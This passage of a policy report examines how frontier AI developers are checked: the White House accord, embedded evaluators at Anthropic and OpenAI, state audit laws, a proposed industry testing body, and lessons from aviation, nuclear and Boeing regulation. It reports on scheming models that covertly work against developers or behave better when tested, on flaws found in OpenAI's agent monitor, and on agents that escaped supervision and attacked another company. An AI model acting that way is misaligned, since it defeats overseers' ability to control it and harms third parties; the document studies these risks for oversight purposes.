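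Ramzanali and Lenhart see the state disclosure laws, the export controls on single models and the proposed federal bills as further piecemeal fixes. All of these measures rely on a public body with deep technical and legal capacity, and no such body exists. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce safety testing and transparency, protect data and promote competition.

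Their diagnosis fits CAISSI well, but the remedy would take years. An agency with power over data and competition as well as AI safety would also face opposition from nearly every large technology company before it opened. The European and British cases suggest that the order matters less than they imply. The EU passed a comprehensive law and still cannot hire enough people to enforce it, while Britain hired the people without passing a law. Trained testers take a long time to find, and a government will need them whether it regulates heavily, lightly or only in an emergency.

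Obernolte tried to act on this by offering an amendment to raise CAISSI's budget to $100 million, which the committee's leading Democrat would have supported. He withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre would need, so Congress was still waiting for evidence that the centre itself would collect.

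## Auditors and evaluators inside the companies

A government that has few testers can rely on private ones. By early December 2026, the White House, two states and several developers had each chosen some form of outside checking, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed another form.

Outside checking can fail at any of four steps: appointing the checker, examining the evidence, reporting the findings, and acting on the report. A company that picks its own checker may pick a lenient one. A checker who sees only the finished model will miss what happened during training. Managers can ignore a confidential report, and a public one achieves little if nobody has the power or the will to act on it.

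### The White House Accord

The accord that Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September runs to two pages. As Mascellino describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from entering computer systems in unintended ways;
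- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes the problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

Listed companies organise their financial controls in much the same way, with internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee. But American law requires the outside firm to follow official auditing standards and the company to publish the firm's opinion. The AI accord has no equivalent requirements. Business Standard points out that it does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The auditor reports to the company's own board, not to the public or the government.

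The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and when reporters asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) quotes the accord's text: "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". That day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with access to new models at least 45 days before release. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that this would give the board and the department too much authority. He preferred a role for "independent judges".

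On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies and announced dates, according to CNA.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place; "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

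Companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which is an odd order because the auditors may at first have little to measure the controls against. The board committees may then be reviewing compliance with standards only days old. The dates are still useful, because from February anyone can ask a company who its auditor is and whether its committee has met.

Directors could hold back a model if an auditor's report alarmed them, but nothing in the four layers requires them to. Their independence is also limited. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so directors who defied him would risk their seats.

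### Why evaluators want to work inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is too late. Apollo studies scheming, in which an AI model covertly works against its developers. A scheming model could do serious damage while it is still in internal use, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on company procedures that nobody can learn about by questioning the model, such as whether monitoring covers every agent. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Apollo argues that no test of a final version could have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

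A test of OpenAI's monitoring in the autumn supports the argument. OpenAI has an internal system that monitors its agents for signs of misalignment. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in it and found vulnerabilities that METR described as novel when it published them on 22 October. If they were also new to OpenAI, the company could not have reported them. Customers never interact with this system, so testing the released product would not have exposed its faults. The vulnerabilities do not prove that any agent had exploited them, but a company that relies on a monitor when it says its agents are under control needs to know where the monitor fails.

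Outside investigators need enough time as well as access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days on site and six in total. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The best public account of AI agents that escaped supervision therefore rests partly on analysis that the investigators did not fully trust.

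### Anthropic's evaluators and the right to publish

In September, Amodei promised embedded evaluators employee-like access, which would let them observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. The company's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for the work directly.

Accenture and Anthropic were already partners. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that they have had a joint business group since a deal in December 2025, and that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess. An evaluator with only one contract risks its fee by reporting bad news, but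 Accenture could also put the rest of its partnership at risk. Anthropic has been discussing pilots that non-profits would fund themselves, which avoids this problem but limits the work to what donors will support.

Evaluators also had to negotiate over what they could publish. Amodei had said that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Yet two people told Reuters, in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic denied that it had sought such control in all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the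 right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over full reports and only redacted confidential information.

The companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their trade secrets. An evaluator who learns how a laboratory trains its models could take that knowledge to a competitor, and the details that explain why a model is dangerous are sometimes the ones a competitor would most want. One safeguard under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but few organisations can do such work. METR, for instance, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI and would at least have to keep separate teams.

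Another proposal would have company employees observe the evaluators as they work. That might prevent theft, but staff would probably speak less freely with a colleague in the room.

### "Employee-like access" at OpenAI

On 12 September Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce (a research laboratory that evaluates AI models) and Goodfire (which specialises in interpretability).

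| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against OpenAI and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak with and can withhold some information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run, less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | Cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
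| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Assessors get much more access than customers do. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive source code, training data, unfinished models and records from monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods.

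Apollo's terms show how much can depend on details. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that the team will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or controls. It will test four claims:

- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests do not provoke it;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
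- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

Apollo faces tighter limits on publishing what it learns from conversations with staff. It cannot publish an employee's statement unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule prevents a report from presenting office rumour as fact. It also lets OpenAI keep the substance of a problem out of the report when an employee's statement is the only evidence.

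Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read employees' Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about management is unlikely to raise it under that rule. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak with more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

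Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also thought the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The three had their own dispute with OpenAI, which had ostensibly fired them for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. But their complaint is about terms that anyone can compare with the promise, and the terms do fall short of it, because employees do not normally need permission to talk to a colleague.

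Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four assessments as useful work by credible groups that OpenAI let in voluntarily. He agrees that they don't meet Altman's pledge, but sees a larger gap than Slack in the fact that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, but for now its assessment covers only the training run. In a lawsuit filed the same week, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

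OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord. They may well satisfy the accord, which requires an independent assessment of controls but sets no minimum for access. A company can therefore comply with it while giving its auditors much less access than Altman offered in September.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Timing affects how much weight findings carry. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before findings are published. Security researchers commonly also allow time for fixes, because publishing an unfixed vulnerability helps attackers. But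 without a firm deadline, a company could release the model before anyone outside reads the warning. METR's reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report appeared on 20 October and 5 November, after Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who work for financial regulators and spend much of their time inside the largest banks. By mid-October METR had six people at Anthropic with employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell expects six people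 to spend most of their time just keeping up, because they must read as many documents as an employee does while designing their own tests.

How much a small team misses depends on how common the problem is. Suppose evaluators read a random 5% of a company's incident records and recognise every serious case they come across. If there are m serious cases, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.95^m

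The chance of finding at least one case is 98% if there are 80, the number Bonta alleges, and 5% if there is only one. Six people could therefore discover that a company often loses control of its agents, but they would probably miss a single disastrous incident. The calculation also assumes that the evaluators choose the sample. If the company chooses the records, the evaluators may miss all 80 cases.

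The main difference from banking, however, is legal authority rather than numbers. Bank examiners work for the state, and the law entitles them to see the bank's records. Their detailed findings are usually confidential, but they don't need publicity to exert pressure because their agency can order a bank to change its behaviour. Embedded evaluators can only persuade the company's managers or, if that fails, tell the public. Restrictions on publication therefore weaken them far more than they would weaken a bank examiner, since they remove the evaluators' only means of pressure.

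Even supervisors with legal powers sometimes act too late. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 although its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses in how it managed risk. A resident team improves the chance of noticing a problem, but someone with authority still has to insist that the company fix it.

### Auditors required by law

Companies can end a voluntary assessment or decline to renew it, so some states have begun to legislate. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that an Illinois law, SB 315, will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. Under SB 813 and AB 1405, California will soon start designating and overseeing independent organisations that verify AI risks.

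Illinois requires each large developer to have an auditor, while California tries to make sure that auditors are fit for the job. The two approaches could complement each other. A company required only to hire an auditor can look for the most accommodating firm, and state approval of auditors may not oblige a company to use one.

A simple example shows how much the choice of auditor matters. Suppose there are five auditors, and each would wrongly approve a dangerous model with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. If the state assigns one at random, the model passes 20% of the time. If the company can sound out all five and hire whichever will approve it, the model passes unless all five would reject it, and the probability rises to

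1 − 0.8^5 = 67%

In practice, auditors would share methods and make some of the same mistakes, so a company would gain less by shopping around for a favorable audit. But auditors also want to be hired again, which gives each of them a reason to be lenient.

Anthropic recognised the problem in the framework it published in June with Amodei's essay. The Decoder reports that the framework would require developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, and proposes a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent "evaluator shopping". Accenture would be a doubtful choice by that standard. A draft bill that Anthropic later shared privately with lawmakers was also weaker than the framework. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the leaked text would let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. It would also override state laws on disclosure,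 evaluation and incident reporting, possibly including the new audit duties. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it.

Being paid by the company does not in itself disqualify an auditor. Listed companies pay their own financial auditors, and a levy on developers could fund evaluators without burdening taxpayers. The danger comes from letting the company that pays also choose the auditor and decide whether to rehire it. A public body could collect the fees and assign the work, so that an evaluator would gain nothing by pleasing the developer.

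Auditors also need to check the right document. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic had already published a safety policy when it wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53. An auditor who checks only the framework could truthfully report that the company keeps its promises without examining the policy that guides its decisions. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can specify a risk report well enough to stop a determined company from gaming it, and sees embedded evaluators as a partial answer. In November Amodei included evaluators with employee-like access among his principles for a federal law. If Congress adopted that principle, companies could no longer set the terms of access one contract at a time.

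### A FINRA for AI

In the summer of 2026, Hassabis proposed giving the checking to a single standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, funded by the industry, that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under a government agency's oversight.

TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a testing body that the laboratories would fund and a board of technical experts, most of them independent, would run. Industry, government and the open-source community would also have seats. The body would test frontier models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the American market.

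Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. Benchmarks would determine which models count as frontier. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* adds that developers of those models would be encouraged to publish technical details, vet key staff and fund safety research. Hassabis hopes companies will want the "frontier" label for its prestige. The only way he gives for an American body to get Chinese developers to submit models is the threat of losing access to American customers.

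His plan is the only one of the four designs in which a failed test could eventually keep a model off the market.

| Design | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Does the public see the findings? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company | The company | Not required; they go to the board | The company |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | The company, or the evaluator from its own funds | Partly, after redactions | The company |
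| State audit laws | The company in Illinois; California approves the organisations | The company, where it hires the auditor | Only if the rules require it | Nobody, merely by virtue of an audit |
| Hassabis's standards body | A mostly independent board | The laboratories jointly | Depends on the body's rules | Nobody at first; later, a model must pass |

Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, quickly praised the proposal. Amodei shares its aim but wants a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, said in July that the industry and the administration could soon agree on something like FINRA. In September the administration settled for the accord instead.

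Ramzanali and Lenhart think the model's admirers overlook what makes FINRA work. FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress has built up over nearly a century, and standards the industry wrote. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves its work, and federal courts have tied FINRA's legitimacy to that supervision. An AI body would have no comparable law to enforce and no comparable agency supervising it. CAISSI is far too small for that role and has no power over releases. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, concludes that self-regulation can be a small part of a broader system but cannot replace it.

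Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, doubts that FINRA is worth copying. It finds little evidence that FINRA has policed brokers adequately even with the SEC behind it, and expects an AI version without such an agency to be weaker still. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, while an AI body would have only a handful to watch and could assign a full team to each. But if six laboratories shared the costs equally, each would provide a sixth of the budget, and a threat to stop paying would be far more serious than one from a single broker. A compulsory levy would remove that threat but would require a law.

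Zuckerberg thinks even this goes too far, and reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. His opposition could matter most in the voluntary stage, when Hassabis's plan depends on every major laboratory taking part. Companies that submitted their models might have to wait up to 30 days for a review, while Meta could release its own at once. In such a close race, a month's delay could make the others reconsider taking part. They could shorten the delay by letting the body test a model while they finish their own checks. A legal requirement would impose the same wait on everyone, but Hassabis wants the tests shown to work before they become compulsory, and that will be harder to show if a major developer stays out.

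## When cooperation with industry works and when it fails

Hassabis proposes persuasion first and compulsion later. Scholars of regulation have studied this sequence in coal mines, nursing homes, factories and banks. They have worked out when it should succeed, and other industries have tried it often enough to provide some evidence.

### Persuasion with force behind it

The standard account is Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They wanted to settle an old dispute between people who think companies obey only under threat and people who think companies can be persuaded to comply. They advise regulators to try persuasion first, punish companies that take advantage of it, and forgive them once they comply.

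One argument for cooperation is that mine inspectors who prosecute every violation spend more time in court than in mines. Companies respond by looking for loopholes, the state writes more rules to close them, and inspectors end up checking whatever is easiest to see. Where technology changes so fast that written rules go out of date, as it does in AI, regulators have to rely on persuasion anyway.

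Whether cooperation works also depends partly on the motives of the companies being regulated. Braithwaite and his colleagues watched inspectors at work in nursing homes. They met some managers who agreed to expensive improvements even where the authority never took anyone to court, others who cared only about profit, and many in between. Threats offend conscientious managers, while the rest exploit a regulator who trusts everyone. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, thought that 20% of businesses would obey any rule, 5% would always try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey as long as the threat to the evaders was convincing. A single evader matters more among five or six frontier developers than among thousands of shops, because it may own the most dangerous model.

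In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite arranges the threats as a pyramid. Most cases end at the bottom, with persuasion. The steps above it are a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally revocation. A regulator needs the middle steps because a drastic penalty is hard to believe in when it is the only one available. If an agency's only penalty is to take a television station off the air, broadcasters know that it will hardly ever do so.

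A similar pyramid applies to a whole industry. Self-regulation is at the bottom, followed by "enforced self-regulation", in which companies write their own rules and the government approves and enforces them. Detailed government rules with fixed punishments are at the top. California's SB 53 falls between the two lowest levels, because the state can enforce developers' own safety frameworks but does not approve them.

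Ayres and Braithwaite suspect that a regulator with very strong powers can be gentle. In a survey of 96 Australian agencies, those with the most drastic powers, such as the central bank's power to take over a bank, hardly ever used them. The survey could not measure whether these agencies achieved more than others, so it is unclear whether they were formidable enough not to need their powers or too timid to use them.

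A company can also win over a regulator more easily when the two are on friendly terms. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want a third party, such as a trade union or a consumer group, to see the same information as the regulator, take part in the negotiations, and be able to sue if the regulator does nothing. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite expects that without such outsiders, regulation will be "captured and corrupted by money power". The outside assessors at OpenAI have none of these rights, only the access that OpenAI grants them.

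Cooperation can also make punishment easier. In the nursing homes, staff tipped off friendly inspectors on nearly every visit, often about problems that head office had refused to pay to fix. These tip-offs are a practical reason to object to OpenAI's limits on which employees Apollo may talk to.

*Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesizes that alternating leniency and punishment works only if the regulator has the institutional capacity to keep the law in line with what people in the industry think is right. New agencies with few staff will find that difficult.

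### The enforcement game

Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, explains the same strategy without assuming that anyone acts out of conscience. A company and a regulator deal with each other repeatedly. In each round, the company complies or evades, and the regulator is lenient or strict. The company's payoffs, shown below, are the usual ones for games of this kind.

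| | Lenient regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 3 | 0 |
| Company evades | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, the company does better by evading, no matter what the regulator does. If the regulator's payoffs have the same pattern, the regulator likewise does better by being strict. They then end up in a legal battle, which is worth 1 to the company, while cooperation would have been worth 3.

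Repetition can change this if the regulator plays tit-for-tat, which means starting out lenient and then treating the company as the company behaved in the previous round. Let w be the weight that the company gives to the next round compared with the present one. It combines ordinary discounting of future money with the chance that there will be another round at all. Over the whole game, the company gets

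- 3/(1 − w) if it always complies;
- 5 + w/(1 − w) if it always evades;
- 5/(1 − w²) if it alternates, evading in one round and complying in the next.

| Weight on the next round (w) | Always comply | Always evade | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 2/3 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.8 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 13.9 |

A weight of one half is enough to deter constant evasion. Deterring a company that cheats, behaves well while it takes its punishment, and then cheats again takes a weight of two thirds. Scholz's general condition, with t for the payoff from evading a lenient regulator, r for cooperation, p for the legal battle and s for complying under a strict regulator, is that w must exceed the larger of

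(t − r)/(r − s) and (p − s)/(t − p)

which are 2/3 and 1/4 here. Scholz put the weight for an ordinary industrial company at about 0.8 a year, so cooperation should hold. But if the regulator needs two years instead of one to find out what the company did, the weight falls to 0.8², or 0.64, and cheating pays.

The threshold also depends on what the regulator asks for and offers. In one of Scholz's examples, demanding more from cooperative companies raises the threshold from 0.67 to 0.92, while letting them reach the same goal by a method that costs 10% less lowers it to 0.23. He cites a Californian manufacturer that persuaded the local air-pollution agency to accept a thicker oil instead of the scrubber the law required. The change cut emissions more than the scrubber would have and saved the company millions. Larger fines help only if they widen the gap between what evaders and cooperative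 companies pay.

### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

A regulator will meet the same few developers many times, which favours cooperation. But developers may give little weight to the next meeting. Suppose a developer discounts the future at Scholz's 0.8 a year and sees a one-in-four chance each year that the relationship will end. A new government might abolish the agency, the company might run out of money, or it might expect self-improving AI to put it beyond anyone's reach. The weight it gives to the next meeting is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which is too low to sustain cooperation. The American testing centre has changed its name twice and lost two directors in 2026, so a developer could reasonably doubt that today's regulator will remember its good behaviour.

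**Visible breaches.** Faster detection can make up for this by shortening the rounds. With a yearly weight of 0.6, tit-for-tat still works if the regulator notices a breach and responds within about nine and a half months. With a weight of 0.8, the regulator has about 22 months. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack published their findings in five weeks, well inside either limit, but the victim had noticed the attack and disclosed it. A developer that quietly skips a test leaves evidence only in its own records, and a regulator without access to them might never find out.

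The theory fits AI worst when harm can't be reversed, because a tit-for-tat regulator reacts only after a company has cheated. If a factory cheats, the result is some extra pollution. But if thieves copy a model's weights because its developer neglected security, no later fine will get them back, and after a large enough catastrophe the regulator may have no chance to respond at all. The AI incidents known so far did limited damage, so regulators can learn from them and adjust, which is how the theory is meant to work. For harm that nobody can undo, they need the power to act beforehand. Ayres and Braithwaite accept a version of this point, since they want sanctions that can disable irrational companies as well as deter rational ones.

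**A credible top sanction.** The EU comes closest to Braithwaite's pyramid, with powers that escalate from requesting information to withdrawing a model, but it has few staff to use them. Britain's institute can only use persuasion. The United States has very few sanctions between California's small fines and a federal suspension.

The summer's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI showed that Washington will use its drastic power, whereas Braithwaite's television regulator could hardly use its own. But Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than regulation under a statute. If a company cannot tell which behaviour will lead to a suspension or end one, it learns little about how to behave from being suspended. Scholz adds that companies have less reason to cooperate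 if they expect public pressure to make a regulator crack down on everyone alike.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

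The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots and air traffic controllers to report such incidents. They were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports. Its analysts remove identifying details before they share a report. The FAA promises not to use reports as evidence against the people who file them. It also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and has a clean recent record. Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations get no such protection.

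NASA has received more than two million reports, most of them about events that the FAA would probably never have discovered otherwise. American airlines had no major fatal crashes from February 2009 to January 2025. Better aircraft, warning systems and training also contributed to this record, so nobody can say how many lives the reports saved.

The crash that ended this run showed that reporting hazards is not enough if the regulator doesn't act on the reports. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in just over three years, and very close in 85 of those cases. The FAA had this data before the crash but had not moved the helicopter route.

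### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 began when a relief valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The same type of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but the lesson had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

Before the end of the year, the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company with a reactor joined. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies spends weeks at each plant and gives it a grade. INPO keeps the reports confidential but presents the grades at a meeting of the companies' chief executives, so they all know whose plants did poorly. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium.

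Peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO, concluded that its influence depends on the NRC's backing, much as FINRA's depends on the SEC's.

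Automatic emergency shutdowns at US nuclear plants fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. Over the same two decades, reactors' output rose from 56% of their maximum to around 90%. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, so INPO was responsible for only part of this improvement.

INPO and the NRC both failed at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. In 2002, workers found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold the pressure. INPO's reviewers had missed the damage. The NRC had suspected this kind of problem and wanted an early inspection, but let the owner postpone it by several weeks. The NRC's inspector general later found that the cost to the company had strongly influenced that decision.

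### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so the law lets it delegate some of the work to the manufacturer. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees checked designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid them and managed their careers. About 45 FAA officials oversaw them. Early in the certification of the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

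The aircraft had new software called MCAS that could push its nose down. During development, Boeing made the software about four times as powerful and let it act on a single sensor's reading. The FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not learn of the change, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, since extra simulator sessions would have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the Boeing employees who answered reported pressure that could compromise their work for the FAA.

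In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the sea off Indonesia with 189 people on board. FAA analysts estimated that without a correction the design might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed for the same reason and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after this second crash, by which time China, Europe and many other countries had already done so.

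Boeing later paid $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. In 2020 Congress tightened the system by giving the FAA a say in which Boeing employees may act on the agency's behalf and by making it illegal to pressure them.

### What differed

The FAA was the regulator in both the most successful case and the worst one, so its general competence cannot explain the difference.

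| | Aviation reports | INPO | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government gave up | Some penalties | Nothing; INPO was an addition | Most of the checking |
| Who did the work | NASA, with no stake in the result | Engineers from other power companies | Employees of the company under review |
| What the regulator learned | Far more than before | Little directly, since reports were confidential | Less than it needed |
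| What happened when someone found a problem | Usually a warning to others; sometimes nothing | Pressure from colleagues, with the NRC behind it | The aircraft kept flying until the second crash |

The FAA waived some penalties in exchange for the information in the reports. When it delegated judgement to Boeing, it also lost information, because its own engineers no longer saw the details that would have alarmed them. The people doing the work also had different interests. NASA loses nothing when a pilot admits a mistake, and INPO's reviewers know that an accident at a badly run plant could close their own, but Boeing's representatives risked their careers if they delayed the aircraft.

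AI regulators could copy aviation's reporting system fairly easily. Under SB 53, companies report to the state that can fine them, much like in the FAA's first attempt at a reporting system. A neutral body that took confidential reports from individual engineers would probably hear about more near misses. Anonymity would be harder to provide, because some incidents, such as hundreds of agents attacking another company, would reveal which company's agents were involved. But the body could still protect the engineer who reported the incident.

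INPO's system of peer inspection among nuclear operators is harder to copy in AI. In 1979 most American power companies were regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching each other. A Google engineer who inspected OpenAI would learn trade secrets, and Google might gain from a finding that delayed OpenAI's next model. But AI developers share the nuclear industry's fear that one company's accident could lead to strict regulation of all of them.

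Like Boeing's representatives, paid evaluators inside AI companies depend on the company they assess for their income. So far they don't approve anything on the government's behalf. If a future law treated a favourable report from a company's chosen evaluator as government approval, it would recreate the arrangement that failed at Boeing.

### Whose side is the regulator on?

In the classic explanation of regulatory capture, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and has it designed for its own benefit. The state can give companies subsidies, fixed prices or protection from new competitors. A few companies share the gains, while the costs are spread across many people. If a rule is worth $100 million to five companies and costs 100 million households a dollar each, the companies gain an average of $20 million, which is reason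 enough to lobby, but a household has little reason to notice its loss. One of Stigler's examples was the board that regulated American airlines, which had not admitted a new major carrier since 1938.

Scholz's game can also produce capture. In his pollution example, a strict agency removes 25 more tons than a lenient one, whatever companies do. If leniency wins political support that the agency values more than those 25 tons, it will always be lenient, and companies will evade the rules in every round. He thinks a well-organised industry has the best chance of bargaining for lower standards when it faces an isolated agency that regulates nothing else. A new agency that regulated only half a dozen AI companies would be in that position.

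Stigler's theory explains economic regulation, such as price controls, better than it explains safety rules, which companies often fight. Abolishing regulation does not reliably help competitors. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that many industries the US government deregulated from the late 1970s, including airlines and railways, later consolidated into oligopolies.

Some critics accuse AI companies of using regulation to capture the market. In Paris in February 2025, JD Vance suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors (Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). That October, David Sacks, Trump's AI advisor, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for state laws that he said hurt start-ups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic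 co-founder, found the attack "perplexing" because the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

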